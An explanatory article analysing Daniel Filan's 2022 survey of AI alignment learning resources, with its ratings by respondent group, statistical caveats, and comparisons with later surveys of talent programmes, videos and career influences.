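# Daniel Filan's 2022 survey of AI alignment learning resources

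## What was the survey, and how did it work?

In June and July 2022, Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, ran an online survey on resources for learning about AI alignment. He listed 24 resources, including books, courses, podcasts and newsletters, and asked people how useful they had found each one. He published the results on 5 November 2022 in *Takeaways from a survey on AI alignment resources*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, with a copy on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum.

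AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people intend and to prevent advanced systems from doing serious harm. In 2022, their work was scattered across many sources. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) counted 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site, compared with 707 preprints. They also counted 1,326 pieces on blogs and personal websites, 582 wiki entries, 494 transcripts of talks and interviews, and 23 books. They concluded that researchers' desire to exchange ideas quickly had made the field hard for newcomers to navigate.

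Filan asked people who had used AI alignment learning materials what they thought of them, whereas guides to the field rest on their writers' own judgement. Marius Hobbhahn (2022) compiled a reading list in *AI safety starter pack* that March because people trying to enter the field kept telling him they had not heard of good materials. In August, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022) said that no good source explained who was working on what, and tried to write one in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*.

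### Filan's purpose, and why he kept his name off the survey

Filan launched AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, in December 2020. He was then a doctoral candidate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, according to CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021). "X-risk" is short for existential risk, and Filan describes an existential catastrophe on the podcast's website as one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. In each episode he talks at length with a researcher about a paper, why the researcher wrote it and how it might reduce existential risk. *Announcing AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast* names his first guests as Adam Gleave, Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch. Shah and Critch had each made a resource that later appeared on the survey's list.

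At first, Filan only wanted to know how useful his podcast, AXRP, was. He has since written that people who make things to help the alignment community become wiser have no obvious way to tell whether they succeed. While planning the survey, he decided that covering more resources would be more valuable. He came to hope that the results would help people choose what to read or attend and reveal gaps for someone to fill. The broader scope also helped with his original question, since a podcast's score means little without other scores to compare it with.

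Filan hosted AXRP, one of the resources being rated, so he had a stake in the results. AXRP also depended on grant money. Respondents who knew he would read their ratings might have rated the show more kindly or more harshly, so he asked many other people to promote the survey to keep his involvement from being obvious.

The survey notice went up on 30 June 2022. The LessWrong copy, *Quick survey on AI alignment resources* (2022), carries no author's name, and a user called Fran posted the same text on the EA Forum. The notice identified the survey's makers only as "an external collaborator" and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA is a nonprofit that supports the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. It runs the EA Forum and a series of conferences and helps local groups, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Effective Altruism* entry.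 Filan credits CEA with a great deal of help in shaping the questions and finding respondents.

On 5 July, Rohin Shah listed the survey in his Alignment Newsletter, giving the author as "Anonymous". The newsletter had more than 2,600 subscribers that May, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry. It was also one of the 24 resources on the survey's list, as were the videos of Robert Miles, who recorded the newsletter's audio edition. Some respondents may therefore have found the survey through a resource they then rated.

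Fran gave three aims for the survey. The organisers wanted to learn which materials had helped people get into alignment, so that they could promote those materials widely or to particular groups, such as students. They also wanted to find out where the field needed more material, and to give feedback to the creators of existing resources in the hope that they would make more or try something new. The last aim was a broader version of Filan's original question, since he was one of those creators.

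### What respondents did

The notice invited anyone interested in alignment or working on it, promised that the survey would take between five and fifteen minutes, and asked readers to pass it on. Respondents saw the list of resources and ticked every one that they had engaged with for more than 30 minutes. For each resource they had ticked, they then answered three questions:

1. How useful had they found it?
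2. How likely would they be to recommend it to a friend who was getting into the field and had not read widely?
3. How likely would they be to recommend it to someone paid to do alignment research?

They answered on five-point scales, one for usefulness and one for the two recommendation questions.

| Rating | Usefulness | Chance of recommending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not at all | 0–20% |
| 1 | A little | 20–40% |
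| 2 | Moderately | 40–60% |
| 3 | Very | 60–80% |
| 4 | Extremely | 80–100% |

Using the midpoint of each band converts a recommendation rating of *r* into a rough probability of (10 + 20*r*)%. An average rating of 3.5 therefore means about an 80% chance that a typical respondent would recommend the resource.

Asking about usefulness and recommendation separately was sensible, because a researcher may have learned a great deal from an introductory book years ago and still see no reason to recommend it to a colleague. The 30-minute threshold was long enough to cover most of a recorded talk but only the opening of a long book, so a person who gave up on *Superintelligence* after two chapters could rate it alongside someone who had finished it. Respondents could rate only the resources they had ticked, so every score comes from people who had chosen to spend time on that resource.

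Filan also asked respondents how many years they had been interested in alignment or had worked on it for pay, and where they had heard about the survey. Respondents could also leave comments. He later posted the survey's code, the results and his analysis script online, after editing some comments to remove details that might have identified their writers.

### The 24 resources

Filan was mainly interested in what he calls secondary resources, meaning material that summarises, discusses or analyses alignment research, or that proposes research for others to do. The term excludes research results themselves.

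Four entries were programmes that people join. AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF) was an introductory reading and discussion course. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Akash (2022), in *Resources that (I think) new alignment researchers should know about*, called AGISF the most common starting point and treated eight weeks as its normal length. The Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) was an intensive programming course, which Akash classed as advanced. At AI Safety Camp, teams worked on alignment research projects. The AIRCS (AI Risk for Computer Scientists) workshops brought technical people together to discuss the subject.

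The books were Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (on the dangers of machines far more capable than people), Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*. Hobbhahn had recommended Christian's book as beginner-friendly.

The list included two podcasts besides AXRP. One is made by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, and covers many topics besides AI. The other is made by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works on large-scale risks from technology. Hobbhahn pointed beginners to several 80,000 Hours episodes and described AXRP as more technical. Rob Miles's YouTube videos explaining alignment ideas were the only video series on the list. Miles said that viewers needed no background knowledge, but Hobbhahn, who liked the videos very much, suspected that some of them required it.

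The list included Shah's Alignment Newsletter and the ML (machine learning) Safety Newsletter for people who wanted to keep up with new work. Shah had started his newsletter in 2018 to summarise recent papers and give opinions on them. The list also included the annual AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison, a long survey of the year's research for people deciding where to donate.

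Three entries were "sequences", series of linked posts on the Alignment Forum. *Embedded Agency* deals with the puzzles that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. *Value Learning* covers attempts to have machines infer what people want, and *Iterated Amplification* describes a scheme in which people use AI assistants to help train more capable systems.

Four more were research agendas: "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" by Dario Amodei and colleagues, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" by Jan Leike and colleagues, and ARCHES (AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety) by Andrew Critch and David Krueger. The survey included these research papers alongside podcasts and YouTube videos. The papers fit Filan's definition because they mainly set out problems for other people to work on.

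The last two entries were talks by alignment researchers and conversations with them at conferences. Both categories are broad. For example, the single score for conversations covers whichever ones respondents had in mind, with any researcher.

The survey did not include some well-known materials as options, such as Richard Ngo's *AI safety from first principles* and regular browsing of the forums, both of which were in Hobbhahn's guide.

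### Who answered

Filan received 139 entries with information about the respondent, but only 99 with usable ratings, partly because a software fault had spoiled others. Respondents described themselves by ticking as many statements as they liked.

| Statement | Number who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Interested in alignment research | 109 |
| Had heard of AI alignment | 95 |
| Trying to move into a technical alignment career ("newcomers" below) | 68 |
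| Spent some time solving technical alignment problems | 51 |
| Spent some time building the field or its community | 37 |
| Spent some time communicating about alignment in public | 36 |
| Spent some time helping technical research without doing it directly | 35 |
| Paid to do technical alignment research ("professionals" below) | 30 |
| Helped to run an organisation with an alignment mission | 11 |

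The numbers add up to 472, or about 3.4 ticks per person, so the groups overlap heavily. A student who did unpaid research while looking for a job could count both as a newcomer and as someone solving alignment problems, and that student's ratings would enter the averages for both groups. Two groups' scores therefore can't be compared as if they came from separate sets of people.

Some respondents also left true statements unticked. More people said they were interested in alignment research than said they had heard of alignment, so at least 14 interested people skipped a statement that must have applied to them. Each group is therefore best read as the people who chose that description of themselves.

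The counts in the table must describe the larger set of 139 people, since 109 people ticked the first statement and only 99 gave usable ratings. Only people who had used a resource could rate it, so each of Filan's group scores comes from fewer newcomers or professionals, often far fewer, than the table lists.

### How Filan scored the resources

Filan ranked the resources by two measures. Average usefulness is the mean rating from people who had used a resource, and total usefulness is the sum of those ratings.

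Suppose that four people have attended a workshop and rate it 4, 4, 3 and 3, and that ten people have read a book and rate it 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The workshop has a higher average usefulness (3.5, compared with 2.1 for the book), but the book has a higher total (21, compared with 14). A reader choosing how to spend a weekend would care more about the average. Someone asking which resource had done the most good for the group overall would look at the total, though adding up ratings treats one "extremely" as worth exactly four times "a little".

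Filan attached a standard error to each score, written after a "+/-" sign. It estimates how much an average would vary by chance from sample to sample. It equals *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread, and *n* is the number of ratings. For the workshop, *s* is about 0.58 and *n* is 4, so the standard error is 0.29 and the average would appear as 3.5 +/- 0.3. The book's standard error is smaller, at 0.23, because more people rated it, although their ratings varied more. With reasonably large random samples, an average is within one standard error of the true average about two-thirds of the time.

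For total usefulness, Filan multiplied the standard error by the number of people who gave ratings, so the workshop would have a total of 14 +/- 1.2 and the book 21 +/- 2.3. This calculation treats the number of users as fixed, so it leaves out the chance that another sample would have contained more workshop participants, or none.

For each group, Filan published roughly the top five resources on each measure, plus near misses if there were only a few, and he included AXRP's score whatever its rank. He ranked a resource only if at least two people in the group had rated it.

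## Which resources did people find most useful, and which did they recommend?

The 80,000 Hours podcast and *Superintelligence* had the highest total usefulness, largely because most respondents had used them. AI Safety Camp, conversations with alignment researchers and the AGISF course had the highest average ratings but reached far fewer people. Filan reported that everyone rated Rob Miles's videos highly, more so than he would have guessed, and that professionals rated AXRP more highly than other groups did.

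### All respondents

Filan did not list how many people had used each resource, but dividing a resource's total usefulness score by its average score gives a good estimate. For the 80,000 Hours podcast, the estimate is 167 ÷ 2.6, or about 64 people. For some resources, Filan gave only an upper limit on one of the scores, so the same division gives only a limit on the number of users.

| Resource | Total usefulness | Average usefulness | Estimated users |
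|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours podcast | 167 +/- 8 | 2.6 +/- 0.1 | 64 |
| *Superintelligence* | 166 +/- 8 | 2.6 +/- 0.1 | 64 |
| Talks by researchers | 134 +/- 6 | 2.5 or below | at least 53 |
| Rob Miles videos | 131 +/- 7 | 2.7 +/- 0.1 | 49 |
| Alignment Newsletter | 117 +/- 7 | 2.5 or below | at least 46 |
| Conversations with researchers | 107 +/- 5 | 3.1 +/- 0.2 | 35 |
| AXRP | 59 +/- 4 | 2.6 +/- 0.2 | 23 |
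| AGISF | 85 or below | 3.0 +/- 0.2 | at most 28 |
| AI Safety Camp | 85 or below | 3.4 +/- 0.2 | at most 25 |
| MLAB | 85 or below | 2.8 +/- 0.8 | a handful |

About two-thirds of the 99 people who gave usable ratings had spent more than half an hour on the 80,000 Hours podcast, and about as many had spent that long on *Superintelligence*. Only 23 had spent that long on AXRP. All three received an average rating of 2.6, so AXRP's total rating of 59 is lower than the others' totals of over 160 almost entirely because fewer people had used it.

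Some resources had more opportunity to reach people. *Superintelligence* had been out for eight years by the time of the survey, compared with about eighteen months for AXRP, and the 80,000 Hours podcast attracts listeners who come for subjects other than AI. Courses and camps have limited places. A low total is therefore weak evidence of how good a resource is for the people who use it.

Respondents rated how useful a resource had been to them overall, so the averages don't account for the time each one took. Participants in AI Safety Camp carry out a research project with a team, while someone could pass the survey's 30-minute threshold by watching a few of Miles's videos. This difference makes the camp's 0.7-point lead over the videos look less impressive.

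### How the groups differed

AI Safety Camp and conversations with researchers averaged above 3 ("very useful") in all three groups that Filan analysed separately. The ranking of the resources below them varied a lot between groups. In the next two tables, a dash means that Filan published no score for that group, usually because the resource fell below the top few.

| Average usefulness | Newcomers | People solving alignment problems | Professionals |
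|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | 3.5 +/- 0.3 | 3.2 +/- 0.3 | 3.7 +/- 0.3 |
| Conversations | 3.1 +/- 0.2 | 3.2 +/- 0.3 | 3.1 +/- 0.3 |
| MLAB | 3.5 +/- 0.4 | – | – |
| AGISF | 3.2 +/- 0.2 | 2.7 +/- 0.4 | – |
| ARCHES agenda | 3.0 +/- 0.7 | – | – |
| 80,000 Hours podcast | 2.7 +/- 0.2 | – | – |
| ML Safety Newsletter | – | 2.7 +/- 0.3 | – |
| Alignment Newsletter | – | 2.6 +/- 0.3 | 3.2 +/- 0.4 |
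| *Embedded Agency* | – | 2.6 +/- 0.3 | – |
| Rob Miles videos | – | – | 2.8 +/- 0.5 |
| AXRP | 2.6 +/- 0.2 | 2.2 +/- 0.3 | 2.8 +/- 0.3 |

Newcomers rated structured programmes highest, with MLAB and AI Safety Camp tied for first and AGISF just behind. AGISF scored lower among people solving alignment problems (2.7) and professionals (2.5 or below), who had less need of an introductory course. The Alignment Newsletter did better among professionals than among newcomers. It came second among professionals, who have a clear use for a regular digest of new papers. Some of these scores are based on very few ratings. For example, at most five professionals can have rated AI Safety Camp, since its total in that group was 19 or below.

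Miles's videos did well with professionals, but among people solving alignment problems they didn't make the published lists on either measure, with an average below 2.6 and a total of 29 or below. Filan's remark that everyone rated the videos highly therefore needs qualifying.

The totals in the next table are larger for newcomers partly because there were more of them, so the order within each column is more informative than comparisons across rows.

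| Total usefulness | Newcomers | People solving alignment problems | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours podcast | 95 +/- 6 | 37 +/- 4 | – |
| Alignment Newsletter | 76 +/- 6 | 42 +/- 5 | – |
| Talks | 72 +/- 4 | 47 +/- 4 | 26 +/- 2 |
| AGISF | 68 +/- 3 | – | – |
| Rob Miles videos | 67 +/- 5 | – | – |
| *Superintelligence* | 64 +/- 5 | 48 +/- 5 | 23 +/- 4 |
| Conversations | – | 45 +/- 4 | 28 +/- 3 |
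| *Embedded Agency* | – | 36 +/- 5 | 20 +/- 3 |
| AXRP | 37 +/- 3 | 20 +/- 2 | 22 +/- 3 |

The 80,000 Hours podcast ranked first among newcomers, fifth among people solving alignment problems, and outside the top five among professionals. Conversations with researchers at conferences ranked outside the top six among newcomers, third among people solving alignment problems, and first among professionals. Their average rating barely changed between groups, so they rose in the rankings because more people had used them relative to other resources. About 35 newcomers had used the podcast, but at most 16 had rated the conversations. Among people solving alignment problems, each had around 14 or 15 users.

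### What people would recommend

Filan published three lists: what professionals would recommend to other paid researchers, what they would recommend to a beginner, and what newcomers would recommend to a beginner. A rating of 3.7 corresponds to roughly an 84% chance of recommending the resource, and a rating of 2.5 to about 60%.

| Recommendation rating | Professionals to peers | Professionals to beginners | Newcomers to beginners |
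|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3.7 +/- 0.2 | 2.8 or below | 2.6 or below |
| AXRP | 3.3 +/- 0.2 | 1.9 +/- 0.4 | 2.4 +/- 0.3 |
| ML Safety Newsletter | 3.0 +/- 0.4 | 2.8 or below | 2.6 or below |
| Alignment Newsletter | 3.0 +/- 0.5 | 2.8 or below | 2.6 or below |
| Rob Miles videos | 2.6 +/- 0.5 | 3.4 +/- 0.3 | 3.4 +/- 0.2 |
| *Embedded Agency* | 2.5 +/- 0.5 | 2.8 or below | 2.6 or below |
| AGISF | 2.4 or below | 3.7 +/- 0.2 | 3.7 +/- 0.1 |
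| *The Alignment Problem* | 2.4 or below | 3.2 +/- 0.3 | 2.8 +/- 0.3 |
| 80,000 Hours podcast | 2.4 or below | 3.1 +/- 0.3 | 2.6 or below |
| AI Safety Camp | 2.4 or below | 3.0 +/- 0.5 | 3.0 +/- 0.9 |
| *Human Compatible* | 2.4 or below | 2.8 or below | 2.8 +/- 0.3 |
| MLAB | – | – | 4.0 +/- 0.0 |

MLAB's perfect score came from just two newcomers. The dashes in its other columns mean that Filan published no rating there, possibly because MLAB had too few professional users to rank.

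Professionals distinguished between what had helped them and what would help a beginner. They rated AGISF's usefulness to themselves at 2.5 or below on average, but it was their top recommendation for beginners, at 3.7. *The Alignment Problem* and the 80,000 Hours podcast followed the same pattern. Professionals rated AI Safety Camp the most useful to themselves, but they were much less inclined to recommend it to a colleague, which makes sense because the programme gives people their first experience of alignment research.

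Newcomers rated AI Safety Camp at 3.5 for usefulness, the same as MLAB, but were more likely to recommend Robert Miles's videos to a beginner. A video is easier than a team research project to suggest to a friend who has read little about the subject.

Filan observed that newcomers seemed to agree with professionals about what newcomers should use, and the top of the two groups' lists for beginners supports this. Both groups gave AGISF, Miles's videos and AI Safety Camp the same ratings to one decimal place, and *The Alignment Problem* appeared on both lists. They disagreed most clearly over the 80,000 Hours podcast, which professionals rated at 3.13 and newcomers at 2.6 or below. Newcomers rated AXRP higher than professionals did. The groups overlapped, though, so some people may have contributed to both lists, which would make the groups look more alike than they were.

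Miles's videos were the only resource to rank near the top of all three lists. A reader on the EA Forum thought other resources had probably tried to serve both experts and beginners, and asked Filan how Miles had succeeded. Filan replied that he had not watched many of the videos and so had little to say.

### AXRP's scores

Professionals gave AXRP an average of 2.8 for usefulness and ranked it second, behind conversations, among the things they would recommend to a colleague. They rated it 1.9 for beginners. In terms of probability, they were about 76% likely to recommend it to another paid researcher and 48% likely to recommend it to a friend new to the field. This contrast is stronger than any between the groups because the same people, about eight of them, rated the same podcast for both audiences.

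The 14 or so newcomers who had listened to AXRP were less discouraging. They rated it 2.6 for usefulness, close to the 80,000 Hours podcast's 2.7, and 2.4 as a recommendation to a beginner.

AXRP got its lowest usefulness score, 2.2, from people who ticked the statement about solving technical alignment problems. This is surprising because paid researchers liked the podcast, and one would expect most of them to have ticked that statement. But paid researchers' ratings of AXRP added up to 22, while the ratings from everyone who ticked the statement added up to only 20, so at least one paid researcher who rated the podcast must have left the statement unticked.

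Filan found the results "a bit disappointing". He had hoped AXRP would help people understand research directions they had not read widely about, which the survey did not quite measure. A paid researcher who works on one part of alignment may know very little about another, and could use a long interview to learn about it. Some of the professionals who would recommend AXRP to their peers may have had this use in mind. But the low rating for beginners suggests that the podcast was a poor introduction to the field as a whole.

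### *Embedded Agency* as an introduction

The *Embedded Agency* sequence ranked well only among people already working on alignment. Among professionals, it came fifth by total usefulness and fifth on their list of recommendations for peers. Among people solving alignment problems, it came sixth by total usefulness, with an average usefulness rating of 2.6. It did not appear on either of the newcomers' usefulness lists or on either list of recommendations for beginners.

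In a comment on Filan's post, brook, a LessWrong user hoping to move into alignment, wrote that many resources advertised as introductory on the Alignment Forum, such as *Embedded Agency*, were "not rated as very useful". Brook added that they had already been concentrating on AGISF, the course both groups strongly recommended.

The ratings support choosing AGISF first, but they are weaker evidence against *Embedded Agency*. Its average among all respondents was 2.5 or below, but so were most other resources' averages, and only AI Safety Camp, conversations and AGISF reached 3. Filan's lists also don't show how far below the cut-off the sequence fell. Professionals rated it 2.5 for their peers and at most 2.8 for beginners, so they may have thought it equally suitable for both.

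### Were conversations rated low or high?

The low ranking of conversations on the lists for beginners surprised brook too, who suggested that most alignment researchers are worse than Miles or Richard Ngo at interpreting research for other people. Filan suggested that conversations are also less polished than videos or essays, because people hold them on the fly, and that beginners may find them harder to arrange. He added that people getting into alignment still found them "very" useful on average, which he considered high praise.

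A reader on the EA Forum had a similar reaction and was unsure how the community should respond. It should put more effort into connecting people if conversations scored low because too few were happening, but less if they scored low because they weren't valuable.

Filan disputed that conversations had scored low. They were consistently near the top for average usefulness, and ranked sixth even by total usefulness among all respondents. He guessed that their limited reach lowered their total, and that people hesitated to recommend them because conferences are rare and meeting people is hard. On reflection, the reader agreed that they had not sufficiently considered how few people conferences reach.

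Filan was right about the averages, which were between 3.1 and 3.2 in every group. His explanation for the weaker recommendations is plausible. Professionals, who can meet other researchers fairly easily, rated conversations at 3.7 for their peers but at 2.8 or below for beginners, who often can't meet researchers. That gap would also fit brook's explanation if beginners struggle to follow researchers who are not used to explaining their work. The newcomers' rating of 3.1 is some evidence against brook's explanation, but these newcomers had already talked with researchers at a conference. They may have known more than the beginner in Filan's question, who was a friend who had not read widely.

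## How far can the ratings be trusted?

Filan's figures support a few large differences, such as the gap between how strongly professionals would recommend AXRP to their peers and to beginners. Most of the smaller differences in his rankings could be due to chance, because some of the highest scores came from only two to four people. Filan later wrote that it was hard to draw very firm conclusions, given the bias in who takes surveys and some vagueness in his questions.

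### Spoiled entries

Filan set up the survey software incorrectly, so pressing the "back" button and changing a rating permanently corrupted a respondent's results. He gives this as the reason 40 of the 139 entries (29%) had no usable ratings.

This fault removed 40 people who had second thoughts about an answer, so it may have biased the averages as well as making them less precise. It was probably also more likely to remove people who had used many resources, and so could compare the most, because they had more ratings to change. If the chance of going back to change a rating was 3% for each resource, someone who rated three resources would have had a 9% chance of losing their entry, compared with 37% for someone who rated fifteen.

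If the missing 40 people had used the same resources but rated them all one point lower than everyone else did, their answers would have reduced every average by about 0.3, three times the published error for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Nothing suggests that they disagreed so strongly, but Filan's error figures don't account for the possibility.

### Scores from a handful of people

MLAB got a perfect score as a recommendation to beginners, 4.0 +/- 0.0, but only two newcomers rated it. The error is zero because they gave the same rating, not because the score is certain. If a third newcomer had given MLAB a 1, its average would have fallen to 3.0.

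Because every rating was a whole number from 0 to 4, readers can sometimes work out the individual ratings behind a small group's score. For example, newcomers rated AI Safety Camp 3.0 +/- 0.9 as a recommendation to beginners, which fits only the ratings 4, 4, 4 and 0. Professionals gave the camp their highest average for usefulness, 3.7 +/- 0.3, which must have come from three people who rated it 4, 4 and 3. MLAB's 2.8 +/- 0.8 among all respondents fits only 4, 4, 3 and 0.

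Filan's standard errors are slightly too small for tiny groups. The camp's four ratings differ from their average of 3 by 1, 1, 1 and 3, so the squared differences add up to 12. Dividing 12 by the number of ratings and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.73 and a standard error of 0.87, which matches the published 0.9. Statisticians usually divide by one less than the number of ratings, because a small sample tends to understate how much opinions vary, and this gives a standard error of 1.0. The choice makes almost no difference for resources with dozens of users.

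Ranking by average also favours resources with few users, whose averages depend more on luck. If a resource's true average were 2.6 and its ratings had a standard deviation of 1, as the 80,000 Hours podcast's did, it would score 3.1 or more by luck about one time in six with four raters, but almost never with 64. Filan ranked resources with as few as two ratings, so luck probably put some of them near the top. The ARCHES agenda, which newcomers rated 3.0 +/- 0.7, may be one of these. The high average for conversations with researchers (3.1 +/- 0.2) is more reliable because about 35 people rated them.

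### Errors on the totals

Filan's error estimates for total usefulness leave out chance variation in the number of users, which matters more than variation in the ratings. For example, about 64 of the 99 respondents had used the 80,000 Hours podcast. If the respondents were a random sample from a population in which 65% had used it, the number of users would typically vary by √(99 × 0.65 × 0.35), or about 5.

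At an average rating of 2.6, that variation amounts to an error of about 12 points, compared with Filan's published error of 8. Combining the two errors gives a total of 167 +/- 15. The same calculation changes AXRP's total from 59 +/- 4 to 59 +/- 12.

The podcast's lead of more than 100 points over AXRP is still clear after this correction. Its 33-point lead over talks by researchers is less certain, at roughly one and a half standard errors, and its one-point lead over *Superintelligence* is meaningless.

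### Three of Filan's conclusions

Professionals rated AXRP 3.3 +/- 0.2 as a recommendation to peers and 1.9 +/- 0.4 as a recommendation to beginners. If the two averages were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.2² + 0.4²), or 0.45. The gap of 1.4 is about three times that, which would rarely happen by chance. But the same people gave both ratings, so if those who liked AXRP most tended to rate it higher for both audiences, the true error is smaller and the evidence of a real difference is stronger.

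There is much less evidence that professionals found AXRP more useful than other groups did. Their average rating was only about half a standard error above that of newcomers and 1.4 standard errors above that of people solving alignment problems.

Newcomers recommended Rob Miles's videos (3.4 +/- 0.2) more strongly than AI Safety Camp (3.0 +/- 0.9), but the gap is less than half a standard error. Without the one newcomer who gave the camp a 0, it would have had a perfect score and beaten the videos. The videos' lead over conversations with researchers is more convincing, because conversations scored at most 2.6 and more people rated them.

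Filan remarks that everyone rated Miles's videos highly. That fits the videos' score of 3.4 as a recommendation to beginners better than their average usefulness of 2.7. Respondents seem to have thought the videos would help a beginner more than they had helped the respondents themselves.

### Who answered, and who used each resource

*Quick survey on AI alignment resources* was addressed to people interested in the subject. Someone who had taken an introductory course, found it unconvincing and moved on would have had little reason to answer. The ratings therefore probably miss many people for whom introductory resources didn't work, which would make those resources look better than they were.

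Respondents also chose which resources to use. Filan later pointed out that when a few people use a resource and all find it very useful, it is hard to tell whether the people who didn't use it would too. A technical researcher might enjoy a three-hour interview that would bore someone else. When a programme has limited places, its organisers also choose who takes part, and they tend to admit applicants who seem likely to do well.

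This makes it hard to tell how much a programme changed its participants' careers. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited 17 AI safety talent programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, even though the programmes reject most applicants and keep those applicants' scores and contact details. She noted that 30% of former participants in MATS, a research fellowship, said they would have taken part without a stipend. She thinks people that motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway.

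AI Safety Camp was the only programme in the audit that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors estimated that 5–10% of participants plausibly became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. They also warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested, so some who seemed to join the field because of the camp might have joined anyway. This estimate is compatible with the camp's average of 3.4 in Filan's survey, because a programme can be very useful to nearly everyone who attends while changing whether only one in ten or twenty enters the field.

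Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that the programme's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, including people who would have got there eventually. This is a fair objection to judging a programme only by how many extra researchers it produces. Filan's respondents could reasonably have called a programme useful because it saved them a year. But measuring the time saved would also require comparing them with people who did not attend.

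### What "useful" meant

Filan asked how useful people had found a resource, but didn't specify for what purpose. Respondents could have called it useful because they learned something from it, became convinced that alignment mattered, or met someone who later offered them a job.

MATS surveyed its former fellows in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 people mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections, and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, so these numbers may not represent everyone who took part.

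A programme could have scored a 4 on Filan's scale for any of these benefits, but books and podcasts can't provide some of them, such as a letter of recommendation. AI Safety Camp may therefore have scored above *Superintelligence* without teaching people more about alignment. Filan now prefers the narrower question of whether people learned something from a resource, and he also asks whether they liked it.

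### A 2025 poll about video creators

Later evidence supports Miles's standing, although it comes from a different kind of question. In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to estimate the cost-effectiveness of AI safety YouTube channels in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. GiveWell evaluates charities.

Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety video creators they watched or liked best. He messaged four acquaintances who worked in AI safety and met the rest over three days, mostly at San Francisco venues. He reported that everyone mentioned Miles first, which surprised him because other channels had more views. Three people told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos.

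These answers influenced his cost-effectiveness estimates. Abramovitch and Chen multiplied each channel's viewing time by several quality scores, including one for how valuable its audience was. They gave Miles's audience a 12, compared with a 4 for Rational Animations, the channel with the most views on their list.

Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos under the name The Inside View, thought this threefold difference was too large. He argued that people named Miles first because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and one of the few who appeared on camera. Trazzi also questioned whether Miles's popularity among AI safety people showed the quality of his whole audience. Trazzi had a stake, since Abramovitch and Chen had given his own channels low quality scores.

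Abramovitch replied that he had not sought out people who worked in AI safety, and that respondents had also named other creators, but not first. He conceded that his choice of venues favoured San Francisco and AI safety circles. He added that Miles's audience came largely from Computerphile, a computing channel popular with young people interested in science and technology. He thought these people were valuable to reach. Trazzi then said the results made more sense if the aim was to reach potential researchers of the kind Abramovitch had met.

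Trazzi's main objection still limits what the poll can add to Filan's results. Asking who comes to mind favors people with long careers and familiar faces, much as eight years in print helped *Superintelligence* reach so many of Filan's respondents. The three people who credited Miles with their careers are better evidence of his influence, but Abramovitch did not ask other creators' audiences the same question.

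### Readers outside the alignment community

In December 2022, a month after Filan published his results, Vael Gates and Collin Burns published *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, a study of people much less familiar with alignment. They randomly selected researchers with papers at three major machine learning conferences and showed them introductory materials on AI safety. The 28 who took part rated how much they liked each item, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was, from 1 to 7.

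Gates and Burns chose the materials, so the ratings did not come only from people who had sought those materials out. This avoids one of the main problems with Filan's survey, although researchers could still decline to take part.

The participants preferred technical pieces written for machine learning researchers. A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt ranked first, followed by a talk by Gates and an article by Sam Bowman. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith ranked last, even though Gates and Burns thought highly of both and knew that effective altruists did too. Participants often complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on existential risk. Gates and Burns concluded that materials popular with effective altruists may not work well for machine learning researchers.

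Several readers doubted that the ratings measured persuasion. One pointed out that Steinhardt barely discusses AI risk until the last post in his series, so people may have liked it because it was less controversial. Another suggested asking participants how much each piece had changed their minds. The materials included a talk by Gates, and participants knew who was running the study, but Gates noted that they seemed happy to criticise.

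The study suggests that people already drawn to alignment are a poor guide to what would interest other researchers. A high score from Filan's newcomers is therefore weak evidence that a resource would persuade a sceptical machine learning researcher. The study does not contradict Filan's results, since it covered different materials and questions.

### What people credit with their careers

In 2023, Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, asked a more open question in a survey of 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks, including AI, or seemed likely to. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) reports what they listed, without prompting, among the four most important influences on their careers.

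| Influence | Share who listed it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| MLAB or REMIX, a similar bootcamp | 2% |
| AGISF online | 2% |

The most common answer, university groups, was not on Filan's list, so his respondents could not rate them. Some of the groups' influence may also be due to AGISF. One researcher described joining an AI Safety Fundamentals reading group run by Harvard students, and someone who did this could credit either the course or the group. 80,000 Hours did well, which is consistent with its podcast's high total usefulness, but the organisation also advises people individually, and some respondents may have been thinking of that advice.

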